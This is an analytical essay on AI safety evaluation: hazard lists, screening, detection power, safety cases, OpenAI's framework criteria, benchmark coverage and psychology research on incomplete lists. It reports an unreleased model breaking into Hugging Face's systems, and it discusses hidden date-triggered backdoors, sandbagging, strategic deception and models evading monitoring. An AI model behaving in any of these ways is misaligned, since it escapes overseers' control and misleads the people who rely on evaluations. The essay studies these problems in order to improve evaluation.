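# Whether naming a hazard obliges testing for it in AI safety evaluation

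## What does it mean to name, list and test for a hazard?

An AI safety evaluation is an organised attempt to find out whether and how an AI system could do harm. Companies evaluate their own models before releasing them, and government institutes and independent firms also evaluate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than a hundred experts, defines evaluation broadly as any systematic assessment, before or after release, of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. Most evaluations start from someone's idea of what could go wrong. If someone names a way a system might do harm, must evaluators test for it? And if the system passes every test they have, what can anyone conclude about the harms nobody named?

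Evaluators can test for a hazard in several ways. In a benchmark, they put a fixed set of questions to the model and score the answers, often by machine. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. In an uplift study, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes methods that examine only the model's output from those that examine what happens to people and connected systems when the model is in use. With either kind, evaluators usually measure a stand-in for the hazard. For example, to judge whether a chatbot helps with bioweapons, they check whether it answers virology questions correctly or shortens the time a volunteer needs to draw up a plan.

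ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's innovation department, says an evaluation report should give at least the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits on how to read the results, and any conflict of interest. Even a simple score needs this context. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that gets 87 right may be no better. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from nine countries and the European Union in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to define beforehand what they are measuring, specify its scope and acknowledge what they have left out. The last is hard to do fully because evaluators can acknowledge only the omissions they know of.

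A hazard is a way in which an AI system could cause or contribute to harm. The term comes from engineering, and ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines it as a potential source of harm. Risk is the probability of the harm combined with its severity. Someone who calls something a hazard claims only that the harm could happen, and leaves open how likely or severe it would be, so a person can name a hazard correctly without any evidence.

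### Two notes from a reviewer

In a hypothetical example, a company is about to release a general-purpose chat assistant. Its evaluation team sends its plan to an outside reviewer, who replies with two notes.

> *Note A:* The assistant may steer users towards products of companies named earlier in the chat.

> *Note B:* The model may behave harmfully only after a date in 2040.

In the ordinary case that Note A describes, a user mentions in passing which airline she flew with last summer. Twenty messages later she asks for help with a holiday, and the assistant recommends that airline's package deals over better ones. A language model computes each reply from the conversation so far, so it would not be surprising if a company named early on influenced a later recommendation. To test for this, the team writes a few hundred pairs of conversations that differ only in which company the user names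 early on. Each conversation ends with a request for a recommendation, and the team counts how often the named company appears in the reply. One person could probably do this in a day or two.

In Note B, by contrast, the reviewer gives no reason to think that anything in this model's training would have produced such a trigger, and does not specify the date, the harm or how the model would know the date. The team can tell the model that it is 2041 and watch what it does. But the model might rely on better evidence of the date, such as years of news stories or software versions that do not yet exist, and the team cannot fake these convincingly because it does not know what they will be. The team also cannot wait until 2040. Yet if the note is true, the consequences could be terrible, because by then people may depend on the model in places where nobody is watching it closely.

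Notes A and B are each one sentence long, and each names a possibility without giving evidence for it. Note A looks like a sensible request and Note B like a provocation, but something other than the fact that the reviewer wrote them down must explain that difference.

### Mentioning, listing, screening, testing

Four acts are easy to confuse. To *mention* a hazard is only to say that it is possible, with or without evidence. The reviewer has done this twice.

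To *list* a hazard is to put it on the hazard list, the set of hazards that the people in charge of an evaluation have committed to examine. Only they can make this commitment. Every other hazard is unlisted, whether someone mentioned it and the team left it off or nobody has thought of it. The hazard described in Note A stays unlisted until the team adds it to the list, however often the reviewer repeats the note.

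*Screening* is a recorded decision, with reasons, on whether a named hazard needs testing, some other measure, or nothing. The second option tends to get too little attention. The team might answer Note B by writing that a test with a false date would reveal little, and that the company will instead withdraw the model from service by 2032. If the company does so and nobody else holds a copy, that would resolve most of the concern in Note B without a test. The record matters as much as the decision, because without it an outsider can't distinguish an evaluator who read Note A and rightly decided to do nothing from one who never opened it.

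*Testing* for a hazard means running a procedure whose result should differ depending on whether the hazard is present. A team's *test suite* is the fixed set of tests it runs for the hazards on its list.

Any of these acts can occur without the others. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, contains a taxonomy of hazards and classes some of them as contextual. Sexual content, for example, may be a fault in one product and a wanted feature in another. Whoever applies the benchmark could therefore decide not to test a particular product for such a hazard, even though it is listed. Conversely, a red-teamer with no particular instructions may stumble on the steering that Note A describes, and so in effect test for a hazard that nobody had listed or even named.

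### Three claims after a clean result

Suppose the team does test for Note A and finds nothing. It could then write any of three sentences in its report, and they are easy to confuse with one another.

- "We tested for X and did not find it."
- "X is absent."
- "The system is safe."

"We tested for X and did not find it" is a claim about what the team did, and it is true if they ran the tests and saw no steering, however poor the tests were. "X is absent" is a claim about the assistant, and inferring it from the test result requires a further premise that the tests would probably have revealed the steering if it were there. That probability is the detection power of the tests, and it depends heavily on how often the fault appears. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a harm turns up in one trial in a hundred, 299 clean trials keep the chance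 of wrongly passing the system below five per cent. This supports Note A if the steering is that common and the trials are roughly independent. But if the assistant steers only one user in ten thousand, 299 conversations would all come back clean about 97 times in 100 despite the fault.

For Note B, the premise is almost impossible to defend. A model with a hidden trigger behaves like one without it unless a test sets the trigger off, so the team would have expected a clean result either way, however many times it repeated the same tests.

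One confirmed instance of steering shows that the assistant can do it, but however many conversations are clean, a different prompt might still have brought it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that evaluators establish a minimum for what a system can do, but do not know how far its actual capabilities exceed that minimum. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly warns that a failure to identify risks through red-teaming does not imply that the risks are low.

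"The system is safe" is further removed still. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and assume that all products include hazards, so the sentence does not mean "X is absent" for every X. An assistant that steers a few users towards a slightly worse hotel could have the fault in Note A and still count as safe, and an assistant without that fault could be dangerous for a reason that appears in neither note. ISO/IEC also observe that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it means protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". They prefer that drafters avoid the word where they can and write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

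That definition leaves unclear whether a date trigger becomes a recognised hazard when the reviewer sends Note B. If an email is enough for recognition, the reviewer has just raised the standard for calling the assistant safe. The words "likely to cause harm" exclude Note B only after somebody has judged how likely harm is, and making that judgement means screening it.

Government evaluators have mostly declined to make the third claim. The British institute AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes its evaluations as not comprehensive and denies that they aim to designate any system "safe". AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the science was too young for independent evaluations to serve as certificates.

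Defending the third claim takes an argument as well as test results. This is usually a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, name four parts. The developer states the objectives, for instance that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths stays below one in ten million; argues that the system meets them; supplies evidence for each step; and specifies the conditions under which all this holds. The system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing, and a critic can attack any step with a specific reason to doubt it, which safety engineers call a defeater. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI developers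 tend to write the case after finishing the model, whereas engineers in other industries start it at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. The bigger problem for the present question is that a traditional safety case depends on a full list of hazards drawn up before operation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this infeasible for AI, because new capabilities and risks come to light only when people test the system under something like real conditions.

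### The dilemma

If nobody can complete the list, it matters a great deal who gets to add to it.

Suppose that every mention of a hazard obliges evaluators to test for it. The reviewer who sent the note about 2040 could then send others about 2041, Tuesdays, or users whose surnames begin with Q. Each would describe a possibility with exactly as much evidence behind it as Note B. Tests take computing power and staff time, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outside evaluators are often short of both. Under this rule, anyone who can send a note decides how evaluators use these resources. A competitor could delay a release for months, and a company that didn't want Note A examined could hide it among five hundred notes of its own. The rule resembles David Lewis's Rule of Attention in the theory of knowledge, under which people may not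 properly ignore a possibility they are attending to. But Lewis was concerned with what people know, not with what they must spend money on.

Suppose instead that mentioning a hazard never obliges anyone to do anything. Evaluators can then test for whatever they like. If the company earns a commission on what its assistant recommends, it has a strong reason to ignore Note A, and no rule prevents it from doing so. It can still truthfully report that its team tested for forty hazards and found none. A customer who concludes from this that the assistant is safe won't learn from the report that a reviewer pointed out a forty-first hazard, which was plausible and would have taken a day or two to test for.

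Presumably some mentions of a hazard oblige testing and others do not, but somebody has to decide which. It will often be the evaluators, or the company that pays them, who will find it easy to judge an inconvenient note far-fetched. One could require them to screen every note and publish their reasons, which would at least expose the worst excuses. They would then have five hundred notes to screen, but a screening may take minutes where a test takes days, so the volume of notes would do less damage. How much less depends on how many notes arrive and whether anybody reads the reasons.

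## How do evaluators decide which hazards to test for?

Evaluators gather candidate hazards and then cut them down to a list short enough to test. Critics mostly argue about the criteria for cutting, because companies publish them, but those criteria apply only to hazards that someone has already proposed.

### Where the candidates come from

Large developers identify many of the hazards they consider testing for through threat modelling, in which experts start from a harm and work back to what a system would have to do to cause it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company watches for, includes an example about biological weapons. OpenAI's experts divide the making of such a weapon into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, and they test what the model knows about each stage, including how to fix laboratory procedures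 that go wrong. Each test therefore addresses a specific harm, but people can only work back from harms they already have in mind. For example, a pathogen expert who starts from an epidemic won't identify the risk of an assistant overselling package holidays.

Evaluators can also start from what has already gone wrong. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws, lists the ways OpenAI hears of incidents: automated monitoring, its own staff, users' complaints, regulators and the press. That summer, OpenAI expanded its monitoring considerably after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered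 riskiest. After the incident, it required monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Incidents are excellent evidence that a hazard is real, but they come late, and a record of them cannot include harms that have not yet happened. OpenAI makes the same point about its own deployment history, and accepts that it may need safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

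A less laborious method is to take hazards from an existing catalogue. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmark builders doing this with published surveys of harms, including the International AI Safety Report. Sharing a catalogue saves teams from repeating the same work, but they will all miss any hazard it omits.

Outsiders can suggest hazards too. OpenAI takes advice from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government "where appropriate", so the reviewer's two notes about the chat assistant might reach its list this way, though the company doesn't promise to answer them. Yu and colleagues would like benchmark maintainers to open portals where red-teamers could submit findings such as Note A. The maintainers would check each submission and credit the finder.

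### Searching a system aspect by aspect

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, criticise evaluators for testing a selection of commonly cited hazards, often without documenting the assumptions behind their choice. They propose adapting probabilistic risk assessment, which rose to prominence in the Apollo space programme and which engineers also use on nuclear plants. Assessors of a nuclear plant break it into components, find out how often each one fails, and calculate how likely a chain of failures is to damage the core. A neural network can't be divided into components with known failure rates, so Wisakanto and colleagues start from aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances (roughly, what its tools and surroundings allow it to do). They call this aspect-oriented hazard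 analysis.

For the chat assistant, the team might write down one capability (the assistant carries details from early in a conversation into later replies), one field of knowledge (travel prices), one affordance (suppose it can book and pay) and one area where it could do harm (users' savings). The team then asks what could go wrong when these combine. An assistant that remembers an airline's name and can pay for tickets might book with that airline without comparing fares. This is a worse form of Note A, and the team has found it without the reviewer's help. Next, the team changes one aspect at a time to find related hazards. If the field is medicine instead of travel, the assistant might favour a brand of painkiller that the user happened to mention.

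Wisakanto and colleagues also tell assessors to look for hazards that arise inside the system, between one AI system and another, between the system and its immediate surroundings, or as effects spread through society. The steering in Note A begins inside the assistant. Between systems, the assistant might bargain with an airline's sales bot, and the two might agree on something neither company intended. If millions of travellers use the assistant, a slight preference for well-known hotels could ruin small ones, although no single user would notice anything wrong. The search would probably not identify the year 2040 in Note B, but it should identify the general worry, because Wisakanto and colleagues include strategic deception, in which a system learns to conceal its capabilities or intentions, among the hazards that arise inside a system.

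For each candidate, the assessors trace a causal path from the aspect to the harm and from the harm back to the aspect. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, because nobody has the accident statistics needed for finer estimates. They also record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook tool combines the estimates into a report card.

Even rough ranges can show which guess matters most. Suppose the steering in Note A costs a user $20 in one of every thousand conversations, and people have ten million conversations a year with the assistant. The yearly loss is then $200,000. Suppose also that the trigger in Note B would do $100 billion of damage. If the probability that the trigger exists is one in a million, the expected loss is $100,000, and the two notes deserve roughly similar attention. If it is one in a billion, the expected loss is $100, and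 Note B deserves very little attention. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, so the team would have to admit that its ranking of the two notes rests on a guess. Publishing the ranking with that admission is awkward, but it is more useful to readers than a bare list of hazards.

The method can't produce a complete list. A team that wrote down twenty capabilities, twenty fields of knowledge, ten affordances and ten areas of harm would have 40,000 combinations. Pairing capabilities with each other would add many more, and Wisakanto and colleagues think risks often come from such pairings. Assessors have to use judgement to choose a sample, which brings back some of the arbitrariness the method was meant to remove. They do end up with a record of the combinations they examined, which an outsider can use to point to one they missed. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that no current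 method can give a complete guarantee of safety.

### OpenAI's five criteria

A search like this yields far more candidates than anyone can test. OpenAI cuts them down with five criteria, which it says it based partly on a similar framework from Meta. It gives its closest attention to a capability only if the capability creates a risk that meets all five:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
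- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: there is a plausible account of how the capability would lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- *Net new*: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator, using the tools of (for example) 2021.
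- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI uses the term Tracked Categories for the capabilities that meet its criteria. In April 2025 these were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company sets a High and a Critical threshold for each, and it runs automated tests on every covered model before release to check whether the model may have reached either. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, approves the account of how each harm might occur. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions, with oversight from a committee of the board. Most of the people who apply the criteria therefore work for the company whose releases depend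 on the outcome.

Both of the reviewer's notes fail OpenAI's criteria. Note A easily meets those for plausibility and measurement, but a yearly loss of $200,000 is about a millionth of what OpenAI means by severe. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers less severe harms, so somebody there might still test for the steering, but the framework wouldn't require it. Note B could describe something severe enough, but the reviewer gives no causal path, and no evaluation measures what a model will do in 2040. The framework does include sandbagging, a more general version of Note B, on a secondary list for further research. OpenAI defines sandbagging as a model responding to evaluations in a way that differs significantly from how it performs under real conditions. Researchers can make progress on that without knowing any particular date.

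A capability has to meet all five criteria, so failing one is enough to exclude it. Slow harms are less likely to qualify, because people don't feel them at once and a company can usually describe some remedy. Unidentified harms can't qualify, because plausibility requires an identified path. The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, included a process for identifying unknown risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a blog post about the 2025 version, favours treating unknown unknowns as a category of threat without having to identify them first. It is hard to see how a company could test for such a category, but it could respond in other ways, such as leaving a wider margin of safety.

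Wisakanto and colleagues make a broader complaint about such frameworks, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They argue that the companies concentrate on misuse and a few technical capabilities, and so overlook what happens when capabilities combine or several systems interact. OpenAI partly addresses this in its 2025 framework by considering a combination of two capabilities, though both were already on its lists. It warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act for long periods without direction could get past the company's own monitoring, weakening OpenAI's control of every other risk.

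OpenAI may soon replace these criteria. On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI's own post that day promised to "evolve" the framework and to bring together its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment, but did not mention how the company selects hazards. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model Critical in cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 update. In November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI had given the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. No new framework appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news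 page, so the five criteria of 2025 seem to have remained in force at least until then. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

### Does "measurable" exclude what is hard to measure?

Read literally, the "measurable" criterion excludes such hazards. A capability could be plausible, catastrophic, new and irreversible and still fail because nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI keeps a secondary list for such capabilities, the Research Categories, which had five entries in 2025: acting autonomously over long periods, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. For each, OpenAI promises to work on the threat model and on methods of measurement, and to publish summaries where it can. It may also demand more of a model because of a Research Category if the model has already crossed a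 threshold elsewhere. But it doesn't promise to test every new model for these capabilities, and it sets no thresholds for them that could hold up a release.

The clearest case is nuclear weapons, which OpenAI moved to the secondary list in 2025 for two reasons. First, the harm is less likely because building a bomb takes fissile material and specialised equipment that a chatbot can't supply. Second, much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so OpenAI can't fully study the hazard outside a classified setting. This second reason has no bearing on how dangerous a model might be, because a model could in principle help a great deal with the classified parts and the company's ordinary evaluators couldn't find out.

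Sandbagging fits the criterion even less well. A model that sandbags does worse in tests than it could, which makes the tests OpenAI uses to decide whether anything is measurable unreliable. The better a model is at sandbagging, the less likely evaluators are to notice. OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or else to assume a cautious upper bound for what the model can do.

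One defence of the criterion is that developers can't act on a threshold they can't measure. If OpenAI announced that it would halt development when a model became "too good at undermining safeguards", but had no way of telling when that was, the rule would either never apply or apply whenever someone in charge became worried. Tests that were unlikely to detect the capability would make matters worse, because their clean results might reassure outsiders.

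This justifies using measurability to decide what to test, but not what to guard against, because a company can take precautions against a hazard it can't measure. OpenAI already trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about nuclear weapons and checks that they refuse, although it can't fully assess how much help a model could give. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. In the terms of the previous section, these are screenings that end in some measure other than a test for the hazard itself. A single list of Tracked Categories is a problem because a hazard needs a good test to get onto it, and only hazards on the list get the full set of precautions.

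Whether a hazard is measurable also depends on how much money people have spent on measuring it. OpenAI promises to invest in measuring its Research Categories, and some may become Tracked Categories if it does, but it sets no deadline. A company that preferred not to know about a hazard could leave it in a research category indefinitely and truthfully report that the science was immature.

Even when a category is on the main list, evaluators may not test everything its name covers. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons as a single category but prioritizes biological evaluations, because a biological attack could be worse. It then uses the results as indicators for the whole category, so a model that is unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology might look safer than it is.

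### Persuasion, on and off the list

In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion along with weapons and hacking. The Critical threshold for persuasion covered models that could produce content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. In April 2025 the company removed the category. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

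OpenAI said that its framework is for harms that meet its definition of severe, that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It didn't cite difficulty of measurement, which is arguably one of the easier parts. Researchers can ask people what they think about an issue, let them talk to a model about it, and ask them again, with a control group who talk to the model about something else. But they can't easily convert a shift of a few points on a questionnaire into deaths, grave injuries or dollars, which is how OpenAI defines severity. It would probably also be hard to classify persuasion as instantaneous or irremediable, because opinions tend to change slowly and can change back. The case for novelty looks stronger, because although governments ran propaganda operations long before 2021, they had to pay people to write the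 messages.

Mowshowitz agrees that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denies that this gets OpenAI "off the hook". He is right, because societies also have to prepare for epidemics and cyberattacks, and OpenAI still tracks the capabilities behind both. The argument from severity is better than the argument from society, but it depends on the threshold OpenAI set and on what it chose to count.

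A year later, OpenAI brought the hazard back in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists four categories of systemic risk, including harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's behaviour, for instance to interfere with an election. The severity threshold is lower than in the older framework, and includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The older framework stayed in use, so the company had two hazard lists that treated the same hazards differently. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

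| Hazard | List of April 2025 | List of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, with two thresholds | Listed, with three risk tiers |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked, with two thresholds | Listed, with three risk tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, with two thresholds | Part of "loss of control", which has three risk tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Listed, but the tiers above the lowest describe only biological and chemical threats |
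| Persuasion or manipulation | Outside the framework | Listed, with no risk tiers |

Manipulation is the only one of OpenAI's four 2026 categories without risk tiers. OpenAI says that its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring how people use a model after release may address such risks better than evaluating the model beforehand. The exploratory approach can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI published tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory too.

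One reason to prefer monitoring is that people who watch real use can see an influence operation itself, including its many accounts, target audience and political moment. A laboratory score for persuasiveness measures none of these. But monitors see the operation only after it has begun, and only if it runs on services the company can observe. Monitoring also can't inform the decision whether to release the model, whereas an evaluation beforehand can. OpenAI could do both, and a modest persuasion study before release would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

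A company can list a hazard without having a settled test for it, so anyone who wants to know what the company examines has to ask what each entry commits it to. Persuasion moved off one list and onto another within about thirteen months. It was probably added to the second list more because of legislators' requirements than because of any discovery about how persuasive models are.

### What benchmarks leave out

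Evaluators who use an existing benchmark also adopt its authors' choice of hazards. Yu and colleagues reviewed these choices across 210 safety benchmarks, which they sorted using a grid adapted from Wisakanto and colleagues. The grid's two dimensions are whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it.

Most of the benchmarks, 170 or 81 per cent, test for risks that people both know of and understand. They might use a fixed set of sentences to look for bias, or a fixed set of tricks to get past a model's refusals. Another 33 test for risks that people know of but don't yet understand well, often by having a program vary its attacks until one works. Five test for problems that specialists have documented but safety testers generally ignore, such as a model performing worse on data unlike its training data. Only two search for behaviour that nobody had predicted.

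Yu and colleagues count benchmarks, so their figures don't show that 81 per cent of effort goes to the wrong place. A single good benchmark for an unfamiliar risk may be worth more than the fiftieth for toxic language. Familiar risks also hurt people, and a team would be foolish to stop testing for them because others already do. The last group is bound to be small, since a risk becomes familiar once someone discovers it and writes a fixed test for it. The figure of five is harder to excuse, because other researchers have already described these problems and in many cases know how to measure them. Safety testers could add them to their lists mainly by reading more widely.

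Yu and colleagues report that most benchmarks consist of predefined prompts on well-understood topics, optimised for ease of measurement. A capability can meet OpenAI's measurable criterion if the company is able to "construct or adopt" a suitable evaluation, and adopting one is usually cheaper. If benchmark authors choose whatever is easy to measure, and companies then treat the existence of a benchmark as evidence that something is measurable, what is convenient for benchmark authors can end up shaping the companies' lists. It is hard to tell how often this happens. OpenAI has the money to build its own tests, but a small company that relies entirely on public benchmarks is much more exposed to this problem.

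Most benchmarks also give little help with ranking hazards. Yu and colleagues found that 79 per cent of the 210 benchmarks relied mainly or wholly on a pass-or-fail rate, and that only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm. Of those 36, only 14 justified their scale by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The rest relied on their creators' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason. Under a pass-or-fail rate, an assistant that fails two per cent of the questions gets the same score whether it told rude jokes or gave instructions for making poison. A team deciding which of two failing areas to examine further would have to read the answers.

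Benchmark developers could save users some trouble by stating which risks they left out and what they assumed about how people would use the system. Yu and colleagues cite a test for attacks on a model's refusals that explicitly states it excludes manipulation over several messages. Note A describes something that develops over twenty messages, so the assistant's team would know at once to look for a different test. Yu and colleagues found this sort of statement in 72 benchmarks, or 34 per cent. For the other 138, the team would have to read the prompts and work out what was missing.

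## What happens to hazards that are left out of testing?

Working out what is missing from a list is harder than it sounds. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this problem in *Fault Trees*, using the example of a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. One tree for the car had seven main branches: a weak battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems".

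The researchers asked experienced mechanics to imagine 100 cases of a car not starting and to estimate how many belonged to each branch of a tree diagram of causes. Another group of mechanics did the same with a tree that was missing three branches. Leaving batteries off a diagram doesn't make flat batteries less common, so the second group should have moved all the cases from the missing branches to "all other problems". They increased that category by only about half the correct amount. People who weren't mechanics did much worse.

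Suppose mechanics with the full tree attribute 40 cases to the three branches that the shorter tree omits, and 6 to "all other problems". Mechanics with the shorter tree should then put 46 cases under "all other problems". If they make only half that increase, they put 26 there and assign the other 20 to the remaining branches, making those causes look more common. If people read hazard lists in the same way, leaving hazards off a list will make everything not on it look safer and the listed hazards look more important.

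The experiment compares two sets of guesses with each other, not with garage records, so it shows that the diagram influenced the mechanics but not that those with the full tree were right.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where is the fault in fault-trees*, tested three explanations for the underestimate. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and put a flat battery under "starting system" when the battery branch is removed. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow concluded that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to such estimates, and that uncertainty about categories sometimes adds to it. Someone who reads a company's safety report usually knows far less about language models than mechanics know about cars, and is probably in much the same position as the people who weren't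 mechanics.

### Naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" covers the same deaths as "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people usually judge the longer description to be more probable. Psychologists call listing the specific cases "unpacking". Unpacking a possibility makes it seem more likely, and unpacking its alternatives makes it seem less likely.

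Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All of them knew that the patient had exactly one condition and that their probabilities should add up to 100%.

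Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave a combined 69% to the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. Every doctor knows about appendicitis, the textbook cause of pain in that place, so they can't have learned anything from the longer list. It either reminded them of appendicitis or made them take it more seriously.

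The effect also changed which tests people wanted to run. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with a fever and a headache who took steroids for lupus. Half the students read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other half read a sentence that also named four conditions inside the skull, such as bleeding around the brain. In the first group, 20% recommended a head scan, compared with 32% in the second. Both groups had the same facts about the patient, so mentioning more possibilities led more students to recommend the test.

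This doesn't mean that the students who asked for a scan were right. In another of the experiments, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man of 67 who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged one of four outcomes, which between them covered everything that could happen:

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dying in hospital | 14% |
| Leaving hospital but dying within a year | 26% |
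| Living between one and ten years | 55% |
| Living more than ten years | 69% |

The averages add up to 164%, and each was higher than the frequency in the medical literature. So naming a possibility that people had neglected can lead them to exaggerate it. The team that received the reviewer's note about 2040 probably takes hidden date triggers more seriously now, although the note contained no evidence for them.

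Two experiments suggest that people aren't simply treating the question as a hint, for example by assuming that a researcher who asks about dying in hospital has some reason to expect it. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 students about the same patient, half of them about whether he would survive his stay in hospital and half about whether he would die. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If being asked about an outcome made it seem likelier, the total should have been well over 100%. Tversky and Koehler removed the hint by telling people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different numbers of children still added up to more than 100%, although nobody could think a telephone number was a hint.

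Outside the laboratory, though, the mention of a hazard is often a hint that it may be present. An experienced reviewer who writes about an assistant steering users towards named companies may have seen another assistant do it.

### Reminders or equal shares?

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, have a different explanation. They think people start by giving every listed option an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. This is called partition dependence, because the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

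The Stanford figures fit this surprisingly well. The short list had three options, so an equal share was 33%, and the doctors gave gastroenteritis 31%. The long list had six options, so an equal share was 17%, and they gave it 16%. But the doctors must have done more than divide by the number of options, because they gave "none of the above" 50% on the short list. The heart-attack figures fit too. A physician judging a single outcome has two options, that it happens or doesn't, and would start from 50%. Four such starting points add up to 200%, so the estimates of physicians who adjusted only part of the way would total more than 100%.

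*Support Theory* and partition dependence therefore predict many of the same results, and both could be partly right. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich. Its results support partition dependence, but the effect varied more with context than the researchers expected.

The explanations have different implications for a hazard list. If naming a hazard works by reminding people of something they know, adding a sensible hazard improves their judgement and adding a silly one should do little. If people start by giving every entry an equal share of the probability, any new entry reduces the shares of the others, even if it is silly. The person who writes the list can then also make a hazard look less likely by splitting other entries into several. For example, a company might list manipulation beside a single entry for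 biological weapons. A reader who starts with equal shares would initially give manipulation half of the total. If the company replaces the biological weapons entry with five, one for each stage of making a weapon, the reader would initially give manipulation a sixth, even though the model is the same.

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. Evaluators could do this with fairly little effort when listing hazards. It might also help to ask how many of 100 similar models would have a fault, because Tversky and Koehler found the distortion weaker when people estimate frequencies. It doesn't disappear, since Fischhoff and colleagues found it even though they asked their mechanics about 100 cars.

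None of these people were evaluating AI systems. But mechanics and doctors see many broken cars and many patients, and usually find out later what was wrong. People who evaluate a new kind of model have no such record to learn from, so it would be surprising if they were much better at allowing for what a list leaves out.

### Sycophancy: named but untested

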